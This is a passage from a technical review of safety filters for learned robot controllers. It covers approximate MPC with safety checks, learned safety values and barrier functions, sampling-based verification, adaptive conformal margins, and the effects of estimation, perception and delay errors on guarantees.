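3. If the plan is safe and costs no more than the stored plan, the robot adopts it. Otherwise it keeps the stored plan.
4. The robot carries out the first command, drops it from the plan, adds a command from the terminal controller at the end and stores the result for the next step.

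Suppose the cart is 1 m from the wall at 1.9 m/s, and its stored plan is to brake fully, which would stop it after about 0.91 m. The network proposes braking at 1.8 m/s² until the cart has almost stopped. When this proposal is simulated, the cart travels 1.005 m and ends up 5 mm past the wall, so the real cart follows the stored plan instead.

The shifted-plan argument proves safety here too, because the robot only follows the stored plan or one that has passed the check, whatever the network outputs. The cost comparison also ensures that the robot reaches its target, because the cost of the current plan falls at every step.

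This deterministic guarantee requires an exact model, a valid terminal set and a safe initial plan, but no limit on the network's error. The check takes much less computation than a predictive safety filter because it simulates one plan instead of searching for the best one. However, it can only accept or reject a plan, so the robot discards the entire plan even if only the last step breaks a constraint by a millimetre.

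Hose and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables that had to stay clear of a wall. Without the safety check, 84.8% of the simulated flights were safe. With it, all of them were, and the quadcopter used the stored plan in about 8% of steps. In one flight without the check, the network's plans were safe for the first 0.6 s, but the quadcopter then hit the wall. With the check, it followed the stored plan for three steps and avoided the wall.

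The check and the network together took 0.21 ms, while the solver took more than a second, which is several thousand times longer. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because Hose and colleagues didn't give the solver a warm start. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* repeats the quadcopter test with the same solver software and reports an average of 21.6 ms for the solver and 0.36 ms for its own network with the check, which makes the network about 60 times faster.

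### Learning to produce acceptable plans

Training also took a lot of computation. Hose and colleagues' quadcopter network needed 9.6 million solved examples, which took about 4,100 hours of processor time to generate, and then 37 hours of training on a graphics card. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* describes a successor, Seq-AMPC, which trains a network by simulating its plans with the model and penalising high cost-function values and broken constraints, instead of copying solutions. Each network trained in under two hours.

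The successor, Seq-AMPC, also relaxes the cost comparison. Near the target, the new and stored plans have almost equal costs, so the original test rejects many good plans. On a simulated Franka arm reaching into a shelf, the original test accepted only 4.4% of the network's plans. Seq-AMPC allows a new plan's cost to exceed the stored plan's by at most 90% of the cost of the step just taken. The total cost still falls at every step, so the convergence proof holds. Acceptance on the arm rose to 97.1%.

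Without the check, the networks broke constraints in 0.6% to 7.0% of simulated runs, depending on the system. With it, there were no violations. The study also asked whether the network was needed at all, by letting the robot simply follow its first plan to the end and then switch to the terminal controller. The table shows how much more each approach cost than solving the MPC problem at every step:

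| Simulated system | Good first plan, followed to the end | Good first plan, with network | Poor first plan, followed to the end | Poor first plan, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.59% | 0.10% | 11.2% | 0.85% |
| Chain of masses | 0.05% | 0.02% | 70.6% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle | 0.04% | 0.02% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| Robot arm | 0.00% | 0.26% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

The network helped when the first plan was poor. With a good first plan, it added almost nothing and made results slightly worse on the arm. The simulations had no disturbances and an exact model, so a good plan stayed good. A real robot would need to replan more often, but its stored plan could become unsafe, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Hose and colleagues leave model mismatch to future work.

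The guarantee also does not cover measurement noise. In the study, adding errors of up to 1 mrad in joint angle and 1 mrad/s in joint speed lowered the solver's success rate on the arm by 49 percentage points. The network without the check kept its success rate of 91.3% even with ten times as much noise. This is probably because noise can make the solver classify a safe state as infeasible and return no plan, while a network always produces an output. The check might reject plans for the same reason.

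### Cheaper optimisers behind the network

To repair a rejected plan, engineers can put a predictive safety filter after the copied controller. This means running an optimiser again, but the filter can use a simpler model than the MPC because it only has to keep the robot safe. Mamedov and colleagues did this for their flexible arm. They simulated each flexible link as ten segments, while the MPC's model used three and the filter's used one. The network and filter together needed about an eighth of the MPC's computing time.

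A copied controller works well in this arrangement. The filter changed few of its commands because they already resembled those of an MPC that respected the limits. The filter interfered much more with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which then ended up considerably further from its target.

The results don't support the claim in the study's abstract that the scheme guarantees the safety constraints will be met. The filter greatly reduced violations but didn't eliminate them for the reinforcement learning policy. It relies on slack variables, and its safety margins are rules of thumb, not proven bounds on the difference between one segment and ten. When Mamedov and colleagues made the simulated links 10% less stiff, even the original MPC violated its constraints a few times.

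Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, make the optimiser itself trainable. A predictive filter with a linear model solves a QP of the form

$$\min_y \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,y^\top P y + q^\top y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Hy + Wx + b \geq 0,$$

where $y$ contains the planned commands and $x$ is the current state. Normally $H$, $W$ and $b$ follow from the robot's model and its limits, but here the filter learns them by trial and error. Training penalises broken constraints and large changes to the proposed command.

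To make this possible, Yin and colleagues unroll the solver, meaning they run it for a fixed number of rounds, typically ten, and treat each round as a layer of a network. In every round, the solver does a linear calculation and replaces negative numbers with zero, as a layer of ReLUs does. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the learned filter needed about one thirty-sixth as much arithmetic as an ordinary predictive filter.

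Because the learned filter is still a QP, engineers can try to prove that it is safe. They choose a set of safe states, then search for a state in the set and a proposed command for which the filter's output would take the robot out of the set. If no such pair exists, the robot stays in the set forever, whatever the policy proposes. The proof assumes that the solver runs until it converges instead of stopping after ten rounds. It also assumes that the robot's equations are known, although training needs no model, and that they are linear. The proof therefore doesn't cover the cart and pole, whose equations are nonlinear.

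In the simulated tests, the learned filter never broke a constraint, while an ordinary network trained the same way broke one in up to 17.7% of steps. The predictive filter used for comparison sometimes found no solution, even on a system whose linear model was exact. Recursive feasibility should have ruled that out, so this filter was probably set up badly. The tests therefore support the learned filter over an ordinary network, but they provide little evidence of how it compares with a well-designed predictive filter.

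## Learned safety filters and guarantees from sampling

Yin and colleagues' learned filter has a simple enough form that engineers can at least try to prove it safe. Most learned filters are ordinary neural networks, and researchers often build them for robots with dozens of state variables, far more than verification tools can handle. In those cases, the network itself is the safety check, and the evidence that it works has to come from sampled runs.

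### Learning a safety value

Such a network usually learns the safety value $V(x)$, the worst constraint margin that the best policy can still secure from state $x$. Let $g(x)$ be the margin at this instant, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the definition that Hsu and colleagues give, leaving out disturbances,

$$V(x) = \min\bigl\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u} V(f(x,u)) \,\bigr\}.$$

The worst margin is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin still to come after the best command. For the cart approaching a wall, $g$ is the distance $d$, and $V$ is the margin $d - v^2/4$ from the earlier examples. At a distance of 1 m and a speed of 2.1 m/s, $V$ is −0.10 m. The states with $V \geq 0$ form the largest invariant safe set.

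Networks learn this value by trial and error in a simulator. What they learn in practice is $Q(x,u)$, the worst margin if the robot applies command $u$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Whenever the simulator moves from $x$ to $x'$ under command $u$, training shifts $Q(x,u)$ towards

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\bigl\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u'} Q(x',u') \,\bigr\}.$$

Engineers do not have to write down the equations of motion. For a robot with many joints, trying every command $u'$ would take too long, so a second network, the backup policy, learns to output the safest one.

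The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes the repeated updates converge. It also mixes the present margin into the value, which can raise the value but never lower it. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per step of 0.1 s, a perfectly trained network would output about +0.10 m for the cart at 1 m and 2.1 m/s, although the true value is −0.10 m and a crash is certain. With $\gamma = 0.98$ it would output −0.02 m, which is still too high but has the correct sign.

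Engineers can also train a barrier function from labelled examples. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) simulate emergency braking from many states and label a state safe if the vehicle misses the obstacle. They train a network to output positive values at safe states and negative values at unsafe ones, and penalize it wherever no allowed command satisfies the barrier condition.

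### How the learned value overrides a policy

The simplest learned filter is a switch that passes on the policy's command while $Q$ is above a threshold and otherwise applies the backup policy's command. Hsu and colleagues warn that the robot can move erratically if the policy keeps driving it towards the edge of the safe set, because control then switches back and forth between the two policies.

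Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, get smoother corrections by treating the value as a barrier function. Their filter looks for the command closest to the proposal that satisfies

$$Q(x,u) \geq \beta(V(x)),$$

where $\beta(V)$ is at most $V$, for example $0.7\,V$. The robot can then use up only part of its margin in each step, as with a one-step CBF filter. Another network, trained as an adversary, supplies a bad disturbance for each candidate command.

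Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, replace the search with a network that takes the proposed command and outputs a corrected one. Its training minimises

$$\lVert u - u^{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\; \delta - Q(x,u)\},$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ a large weight. If some command is safe, the cheapest solution is the smallest correction that restores the margin. If none is, the second term dominates and the filter chooses roughly the command with the least predicted harm. An ordinary CBF filter has no solution in that case.

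### When the value is too optimistic

If the network underestimates the value, the filter intervenes too early and the robot loses some performance, but overestimates are dangerous. Suppose the network's value for the cart is 5 cm too high. A policy that always commands full acceleration can then bring the cart to 1 m from the wall at 2.05 m/s, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s despite full braking. A policy that keeps pushing against the edge of the learned safe set is likely to eventually reach a state where the network overestimates the value.

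One cause is missing data. Zhang and colleagues tested their filter on essentially a cart between two walls, with a reward for going through them. Trained normally, the filter maintained safety in every run where that was possible. They then left out the training runs in which the backup policy had driven the cart, so the network had seen few of the commands it was meant to recommend. Average safety over three training attempts fell to 84%. The reported spread is consistent with two filters that were always safe and a third that failed about half the time, so one successful training attempt is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

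The barrier's inputs can also leave out something important. Bhave and Khound trained a barrier for a simulated aircraft in a vertical plane, but its inputs didn't include whether the obstacle was above or below. The direction matters because an aircraft climbing towards an obstacle can slow down only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity act, while one descending towards it can use its engine. In 65 fast approaches from below where braking could have prevented a collision, the aircraft collided 16 times with this barrier and 5 times with one that received the direction as an input. The two barriers did about equally well in approaches from above.

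A more thorough search for commands doesn't necessarily improve safety. On a simulated car, Zhang and colleagues replaced their correction network with a search over 1,025 random commands. From the commands that the value network rated as safe, the search picked the one closest to the proposal. Safety fell from 100% to 97%. They don't explain why, but the search may have picked commands whose value the network overestimated, just as an optimiser exploits errors in a learned model.

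### Learned filters on legged robots

Learned filters are most attractive for legged robots, because full models of these robots are too large for a grid and awkward for an optimiser. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) treats a four-legged Unitree Go1 as a simple vehicle with a forward speed and a turning rate, and everything else, such as slipping feet, as a disturbance. The filter's value network takes a lidar scan and a disturbance bound that the robot estimates from its recent motion. On the physical robot, the filter overrode several planners and walking controllers without retraining, as well as a person who was trying to steer the robot into obstacles.

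The filter could work with all of them because it learned the value of the best policy. *λ-Reachability* (2026) instead learns the value of one given humanoid policy from 2,048 simulated robots that each run for 1,000 steps. Lin and colleagues point out that engineers who use this kind of value have to retrain the safety controller whenever they fine-tune the policy.

Other filters use the robot's full state. In *MAGICS* (2024), a learned filter kept a Unitree Go2 on its feet for 25 seconds while a person tugged at it with a peak force above 120 N. Oh and colleagues gave the same type of robot a harder task, to jump across a 25 cm gap with a policy that only knew how to walk forward. A filter that merely avoids falls would keep the robot on the near side. They therefore trained two values, one for staying safe on the far side and one for reaching a state from which that is possible. In 1,000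 simulated episodes per filter, with an adversary pushing the robot with up to 30 N:

| What the filter learned to do | Never failed | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach it and stay safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

Oh and colleagues prove that their filter, given exact values, always keeps the robot in states from which success is possible. The proof doesn't cover learned values, and the robot still failed in about one episode in eight. Oh and colleagues also show a successful jump on the physical Go2 but give no success rate.

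Zhang and colleagues' filter controlled a humanoid with 29 joints that had to stay out of a space reserved for a person. A fall outside that space counted as safe. In 4,096 simulated walks, the robot stayed out 80% of the time without the filter and 99.95% of the time with it, failing twice. A CBF filter based on a very simple model of the robot did equally well but reduced task performance more. When something pushed the robot at the start, it stayed safe in 85.5% of runs with the learned filter and 84.5% with the best CBF filter, a difference that chance could explain. A physical Unitree G1 recovered from a light push and fell away from the protected space after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues call these demonstrations qualitative and state that the filter has no formal guarantee.

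People make good test opponents because they behave in ways that weren't simulated. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a Go2 played an attack-and-defence game against a person, with its policy and safety filter running 50 times a second. Two comparison policies were safe in only 30% to 60% of trials when attacking. A third, trained with a safety constraint, violated it on every attack and never scored. Shirwatkar and colleagues consider unfamiliar situations the general weakness of learned filters for legged robots, so Shield-Loco uses a predictive filter instead.

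### What 459 runs without a failure show

Suppose a network fails in at least 1% of runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is then at most $0.99^n$, which drops below 1% at $n = 459$. So 459 runs without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence. For a failure rate $\varepsilon$ and a chance $\delta$ of being misled, engineers need

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

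This takes far fewer runs than the 26,500 that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of 1%, because the test allows no failures. The test is also strict, so a network that fails once in a thousand runs has a 37% chance of being rejected. Showing that the failure rate is below a smaller limit takes proportionally more runs, and a limit of one in a million takes 4.6 million runs.

The result applies only to the simulator used for the runs, with its friction, delays and sensor noise. It also depends on how engineers choose the starting states. If they sample uniformly from a 12-dimensional region, only about one starting state in 4,000 lies in the inner half of the range in every dimension, where a real robot would usually start. The test then covers ordinary conditions mainly through runs that pass through the middle of the region on their way to the target.

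The length of a run matters too, because small risks add up over a long job, as they do with a per-step bound.

Engineers who repair a network after a failed test and test it again also have to account for the number of attempts. If ten versions each fail in 1% of runs, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one passes a test designed for 99% confidence. Requiring 99.9% confidence in each test lowers that chance to about 1% and takes only 688 runs per test.

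### Networks verified by sampling on real hardware

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, built this kind of test into training. Their study, from August, covers a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables, and a quadrotor with 12. There is no filter, so the network's commands go straight to the motors. The procedure has four steps:

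1. Design a linear controller, with fixed gains, and compute an ellipsoid of starting states from which it is provably safe if the robot follows a linear model.
2. Train a network to control the robot from states in this ellipsoid, using a nonlinear simulator.
3. Test the network on new random runs, with a failure rate of 1% and a confidence of 99%. A run fails if it breaks a constraint or performs worse than a set minimum. Add any failed runs to the training set and train again.
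4. When a network passes, enlarge the ellipsoid along one axis and return to step 2. If no network passes on the larger ellipsoid, go back to the last one that worked and try another axis.

Training the quadrotor networks took 14 and 32 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the certified ellipsoid for the cart and pole, and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. Because the cart and pole has four dimensions and the quadrotor has 12, both regions are about 1.57 times as wide as the ellipsoid in each dimension on average.

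The guarantees for the two regions also differ. The linear controller's certificate covers every state in the ellipsoid for all time, but only for a linear model without disturbances. The network's certificate allows a failure rate of up to 1% within a limited time, but in a more realistic simulator. Curcio and colleagues didn't run the same sampling test on the linear controller, which may well have been safe in much of the larger region too. The factors 6.14 and 224 therefore partly reflect how conservative the mathematical certificate is.

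In the larger regions, four policies trained by standard reinforcement learning failed in 7% to 20% of runs with the cart and pole and in 15% to 54% with the quadrotor. Their average reward had levelled off during training, so average performance doesn't replace a safety test.

Curcio and colleagues compared the linear controller on hardware with two networks that had passed the test, one of them trained with noise in its measurements and commands. The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage while cameras tracked its position. All three controllers completed the course in still air, but the linear one was slower. When a powerful fan blew at the quadrotor, the linear controller failed, while both networks kept it flying. The network trained with noise followed the course most closely.

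On the cart and pole, the linear controller kept working in the fan's wind but was less accurate in most trials. In still air, the linear controller took 19 to 20 seconds to settle, while the network trained with noise took less than two. The other network took 14 to 19 seconds, although it had passed the same test on the same region. Most of the improvement on this robot therefore seems to come from the noise in training, not from the size of the verified region.

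A linear controller with fixed gains is also a modest baseline. The study didn't include MPC, which could have planned with a nonlinear model and an estimate of the wind. The results show that networks verified by sampling can work on physical robots, but not that they make robots safer than an optimiser would.

The first-round networks had passed the test on the original, smaller ellipsoid, but some failed when Curcio and colleagues tried them elsewhere. Neither quadrotor network completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one crashed. One of the two cart networks failed to balance the pole. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving from simulation to a real robot. That may be right, but the later networks had also trained for longer, which could have helped by itself.

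### One barrier for every obstacle

Curcio and colleagues' certificate applies to one robot doing one task. Bhave and Khound wanted a barrier that still works when the obstacles move to new places. Their network describes the robot's state relative to a single obstacle, and the filter evaluates the network once for each obstacle on the map.

This works only if the relative description contains enough information to predict how it will change. The aircraft barrier without directions lacked that information. For the quadrotor, they express the obstacle's position, the velocity and the direction of gravity as seen from the quadrotor's body, and prove that this is enough. If the barrier condition holds for one obstacle, it holds for each obstacle on every map. The filter still needs a single command that satisfies every obstacle's condition, and they assume that one exists. They checked the quadrotor's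 condition only at sampled states, and it held at more than 99% of those near the edge of the safe set.

In November 2026 they reported simulated tests of three systems: a point that accelerates in any direction, the aircraft and the quadrotor. Each system made 288 runs, starting at rest from 12 points on each of 24 maps. None collided, which gives an upper limit of 1.04% on each system's collision rate with 95% confidence if the runs are independent. They note that runs on the same map aren't independent. In the extreme case, where all 12 runs on a map succeed or fail together, there are 24 independent trials and the limit rises to about 12%. The true limit lies between these two values. They had also used these maps while developing the controller, but there were no collisions on 24 new maps either.

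The quadrotor's record is due to both the barrier and a check on each command. Before applying a command, the controller simulates it for one step, followed in one version by 1.3 seconds of braking, and rejects it if the barrier becomes negative. The quadrotor collided in 5 of 576 runs with the barrier alone, and in 10 or 23 of 288 runs, depending on the version, with the check alone. Bhave and Khound haven't proved that the check works, and even with it a few runs entered the 40 cm buffer around the obstacles.

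A hand-designed barrier with well-chosen settings and the longer check was also free of collisions and reached the goal slightly more often. But the learned barrier identified more states as safe. Of 288 starts at high speed towards an obstacle, it accepted 48 and the hand-designed barrier accepted 27, and none of these led to a collision. With more aggressive settings, the hand-designed barrier accepted far more, but many of those starts ended in a collision.

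### Adjusting the margin as the robot moves

All these tests take place before deployment. A robot can also measure its value network's error as it moves and widen its margin to match.

Conformal prediction is a general method for turning past errors into a margin. Suppose a filter has recorded 99 errors, and the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. That error then has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest recorded error, whatever the distribution of errors. The same reasoning gives the one-in-eleven chance from the Crazyflie's calibration flights. But errors from successive steps of one run don't meet the condition that every rank is equally likely, because a gust or a slippery patch affects many steps in a row.

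Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a version that adapts during the run. After each step, their filter compares the predicted $Q$ with the training target $y$, which it can calculate once the next camera image arrives. The overestimate is $\max\{Q - y, 0\}$. The filter sets its margin so that a fraction $\alpha_t$ of past overestimates exceeds it, and the policy keeps control only if $Q$ clears a threshold by at least this margin. The fraction then changes according to

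$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate the designer accepts, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each such error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. In the long run, errors therefore occur in one step out of five.

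This holds even if conditions change, and the theorem also covers a finite number of steps $T$:

$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha \right| \leq \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ also starts at 0.2, the right-hand side is $17/T$. In a run of 600 steps, up to 23% of steps can then be errors, and they can occur in a row. During the first 21 steps, the bound allows every step to be an error. This is a weak guarantee for a single run, since one error can be enough to cause a collision.

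The errors come from comparing the network's prediction with a target that comes partly from the same network, so they aren't collisions. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee, and they don't assume that the backup policy is safe.

The filter was tested in two simulations with camera images. In the first, a car drove around two obstacles, and random changes to its steering made the value network less accurate. With a fixed threshold, the car spent an average of 4.8 steps per run in states the network rated as unsafe, and the adaptive margin cut this to 1.7. In the second, a car with more complicated dynamics collected as many goals as it could in 1,000 steps. Unsafe steps fell from 140 with a fixed threshold to 20 with the most cautious adaptive setting, while goals fell from 1.16 to 0.80 per run. Without a filter, the car collected 5.92 goals per run.

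In both tests, a step counted as unsafe if the learned value was too low, and Huriot and colleagues didn't report how often the cars hit an obstacle. A network that consistently overestimates the value could do well on this measure and still let the car crash.

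## What a guarantee about a model says about a physical robot

A robot can hit something even when its safety filter's learned value indicates that it is safe. It can also do so despite a formal proof of safety, because proofs about both filters and networks assume that the state is known, commands take effect at once, contact behaves as modelled, obstacles are where perception places them, and the safety software keeps running. Any of these five assumptions can fail on a physical robot.

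### Acting on an estimated state

Suppose the cart's distance sensor reads 10 cm too high. When the wall is 1 m away, the filter uses 1.1 m in its calculation and permits a speed of almost 2.1 m/s. Even if the cart brakes fully from that speed, it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

If designers know how large the errors can be, they can build the filter for the worst case. With errors of up to 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, a cart with an estimated speed of 1.9 m/s may really be moving at 2 m/s and need 1 m to stop. The filter then has to keep the estimated distance above 1.1 m, compared with 0.90 m for exact measurements. Only errors in one direction are dangerous, since a cart that is farther away than it seems just brakes early. The filter in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore needs a limit only on how far the estimate can overstate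 safety.

In a predictive filter, an error in the current estimate affects the whole plan. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, handle this with an output-feedback filter, which works from noisy, incomplete measurements and carries a bound on the estimation error along the plan. In simplified form, it tracks two quantities:

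$$e_{k+1} = \rho_e\, e_k + \sigma_e, \qquad s_{k+1} = \rho_s\, s_k + c\, e_k + \sigma_s.$$

Here $e_k$ bounds the distance between the real state and the estimate, and $s_k$ bounds the distance between the estimate and the plan. The factors $\rho_e$ and $\rho_s$ set how quickly old errors fade, $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_s$ are the amounts that noise and disturbances add at each step, and $c$ sets how much estimation error adds to $s_k$. The filter accepts a plan only if every real state within these bounds meets the constraints. If the filter starts with a feasible plan and a correct error bound, the robot meets its constraints at every later step, whatever the policy commands.

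In the study's example, $\rho_e = 0.67$, so an initial estimation error shrinks to less than 2% of its size in ten steps. With $\rho_s = 0.78$ and $c = 1.04$, a lasting estimation error adds up to $1.04/0.22 \approx 4.7$ times its own size to $s_k$, in scaled units. A better sensor can therefore free up a lot of room by reducing $s_k$. The test used a simulated mass on a spring, with measurements of its position but not its speed, and the filter began with the exact state.

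In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for barrier filters. They predict a backup manoeuvre from the estimated state, surround it with an envelope to account for the estimation error, and show that some allowed command always keeps the true state safe. Their model has no disturbances, and they also tested the method only in simulation.

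Obstacles create a further difficulty because the robot may be on either side of an obstacle's centre line, and swerving left is correct in one case and wrong in the other. A filter that requires a single command to be safe for every possible state may stall, while one that only adds a margin at the estimated state tends to allow more collisions as the error grows. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) take the worst case only for the part of the barrier condition that doesn't depend on the command. They then train a network to supply a smaller margin, which gives up the formal guarantee. In 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights with large estimation errors, a standard CBF filter failed in 17.7% and neither of the new filters failed.

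Rober and colleagues also tested the learned version on a four-legged Unitree Go2 that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The standard filter was safe in 7 of 10 runs and the learned one in all 10. If the two were equally safe, all three collisions would still happen with the standard filter about one time in ten by chance. They also gave the learned filter an error bound set to cover both errors, which a robot in an unfamiliar building would not know in advance.

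### Verifying a controller under state uncertainty

When the proof includes the network, it must also cover estimation errors as additional inputs. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) combines the sensor, the estimator, the controller and the equations of motion into one system whose only free inputs are errors and disturbances. A computation on a grid then finds the states from which some sequence of errors leads to failure.

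One of Lin and colleagues' examples is a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 s. A network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. They proved that the aircraft is safe from its starting position if the errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of those observed. With bounds that cover 99.7%, some sequence of errors takes it off the runway, although other settings of the steering formula remain safe with those bounds.

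The coverage figure applies to single images. A 20 s run at ten images a second uses 200 of them, so if errors were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one error fell outside the proven bounds. The proof would then no longer cover that run, although one large error would rarely push the aircraft off the runway, because the proof already allows for the worst error within the bounds at every instant.

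Their other example compares MPC with a network trained to copy it. A simulated rover drives around obstacles in the dark at 1 m/s, and the possible error in each position coordinate grows by 0.1 m every second until the rover turns on its headlights. The verifier found more unsafe states for the network than for the MPC. Part of the difference comes from imperfect copying and part from loose bounds on the network's output. To stay provably safe, the network has to turn on the lights slightly earlier.

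Random testing missed many of the MPC's unsafe states, even though Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every state on the grid. The result had settled after a tenth of the runs, so more runs would hardly have helped. Random errors seldom combine in the worst way, while the grid computation searches for the worst combination. However, both examples have only three state variables, and grids become impractical beyond about six.

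### When a network locates the obstacles

If a network supplies the obstacle positions, an MPC filter's safety argument depends on that network, even though it doesn't depend on the policy. A margin covers small position errors but not an obstacle that the network fails to detect.

Engineers can estimate the margin by comparing the network's output with measured obstacles. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges each detected obstacle until the enlarged region contains the real one with a chosen probability. That probability has to be high because the chance of at least one miss grows with every obstacle the robot passes.

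The errors also vary with the situation. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites camera images that blur at high speed and lidar rays that reflect at certain angles. A single bound for all conditions has to cover the worst of them, so the paper uses a bound that depends on the state. The calibration data must still resemble what the robot will see, and a new policy may take the robot into situations that the data doesn't cover.

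Several recent studies test camera-fed filters on robot arms run by vision-language-action (VLA) policies. *VLSA* (2025) represents the arm's gripper and the obstacle as ellipsoids and uses a CBF filter to keep them apart. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the protection to the wrist and forearm. A vision-language model names the object to avoid, a second network finds it in the image, and depth measurements give its shape. A camera then tracks its movement.

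Averaged over six kinds of hazard movement in simulation, collisions fell from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3%. A collision here means that the object moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been. For the condition in which the hazard moves 30 cm, Agarwal and Raghunathan replaced the perception system step by step with exact information:

| Information given to the filter | Episodes with a collision |
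|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Shape and position estimated once, at the start | 30.3% |
| Estimated shape, movement tracked by camera | 22.4% |
| Estimated shape, true movement | 20.2% |
| Exact shape, true movement | 18.4% |

Perfect information would thus have removed only 4 of the remaining 22 percentage points. The other collisions must have different causes. Possible causes are that the filter approximates how the arm's links move, leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded, and passes on the policy's raw command when its own problem has no solution.

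The average also does not show a failure that no margin can fix. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model chose a plausible but wrong description, so the filter guarded the wrong object. On a physical SO-101 arm, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, which is a large improvement but far from a guarantee.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, avoid the naming step by treating almost everything the sensors detect as an obstacle. They combine two lidars and two stereo cameras into a map of occupied space and compute a barrier function from it by solving Poisson's equation,

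$$\nabla^2 h = f, \qquad f < 0,$$

with $h = 0$ on every obstacle surface. The solution is smooth and positive throughout the free space, so engineers don't need a separate formula for each object.

In simulation, this filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%, compared with 73.0% for VLSA. VLSA completed more tasks overall, but the two completed about as many without a collision. Some of the remaining collisions involved obstacles that the simulated sensors did not detect.

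On a physical Franka arm, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the arm moved a banana into a bowl. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the barrier value stayed positive throughout, but they don't give a success rate over repeated trials. The barrier value is weak evidence of safety by itself, because it is computed from the filter's own map and would look the same if the map had missed an obstacle.

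Even this system relies on a detection network. The arm has to touch the banana and the bowl, so the network marks both and the software deletes them from the map. If a mark is misplaced, the software could delete a real obstacle. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) depends even more on a learned component, because it locates what needs protecting using the policy's own attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence the policy's output. If that attention misses a glass, the filter may miss it too.

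Some constraints, such as not spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to express as distances. Latent safety filters, the subject of *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), estimate such risks using a world model learned from camera images. Because the perception, the dynamics and the safety value are all learned, engineers can check little of the system independently.

The filter's corrections can also worsen the policy's performance. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that these corrections push the robot away from the situations in the policy's training demonstrations, and addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations.

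Perception errors weaken guarantees about both a safety filter and a VLA policy, but the filter needs only a few quantities, such as the distance to the nearest object, which engineers can check with a tape measure or a second sensor. A proof about the policy would have to cover the images themselves, and nobody has a complete mathematical description of every image a kitchen can produce. A filter can also use lidar while the policy uses cameras, which makes it less likely that one fault will affect both.

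### Late measurements and late commands

At 2 m/s, the cart needs 1 m to stop. If its brakes respond 0.1 s late and it keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² in the meantime, it needs 1.42 m.

A predictive filter can allow for a known delay as it does for solving time, by planning from a predicted state. In a proof about a network, each pending command becomes another state variable, which can make verification much slower. Whether a network passes can also depend on its update rate, as with the pendulum controller that passed at one rate and failed with continuous updates.

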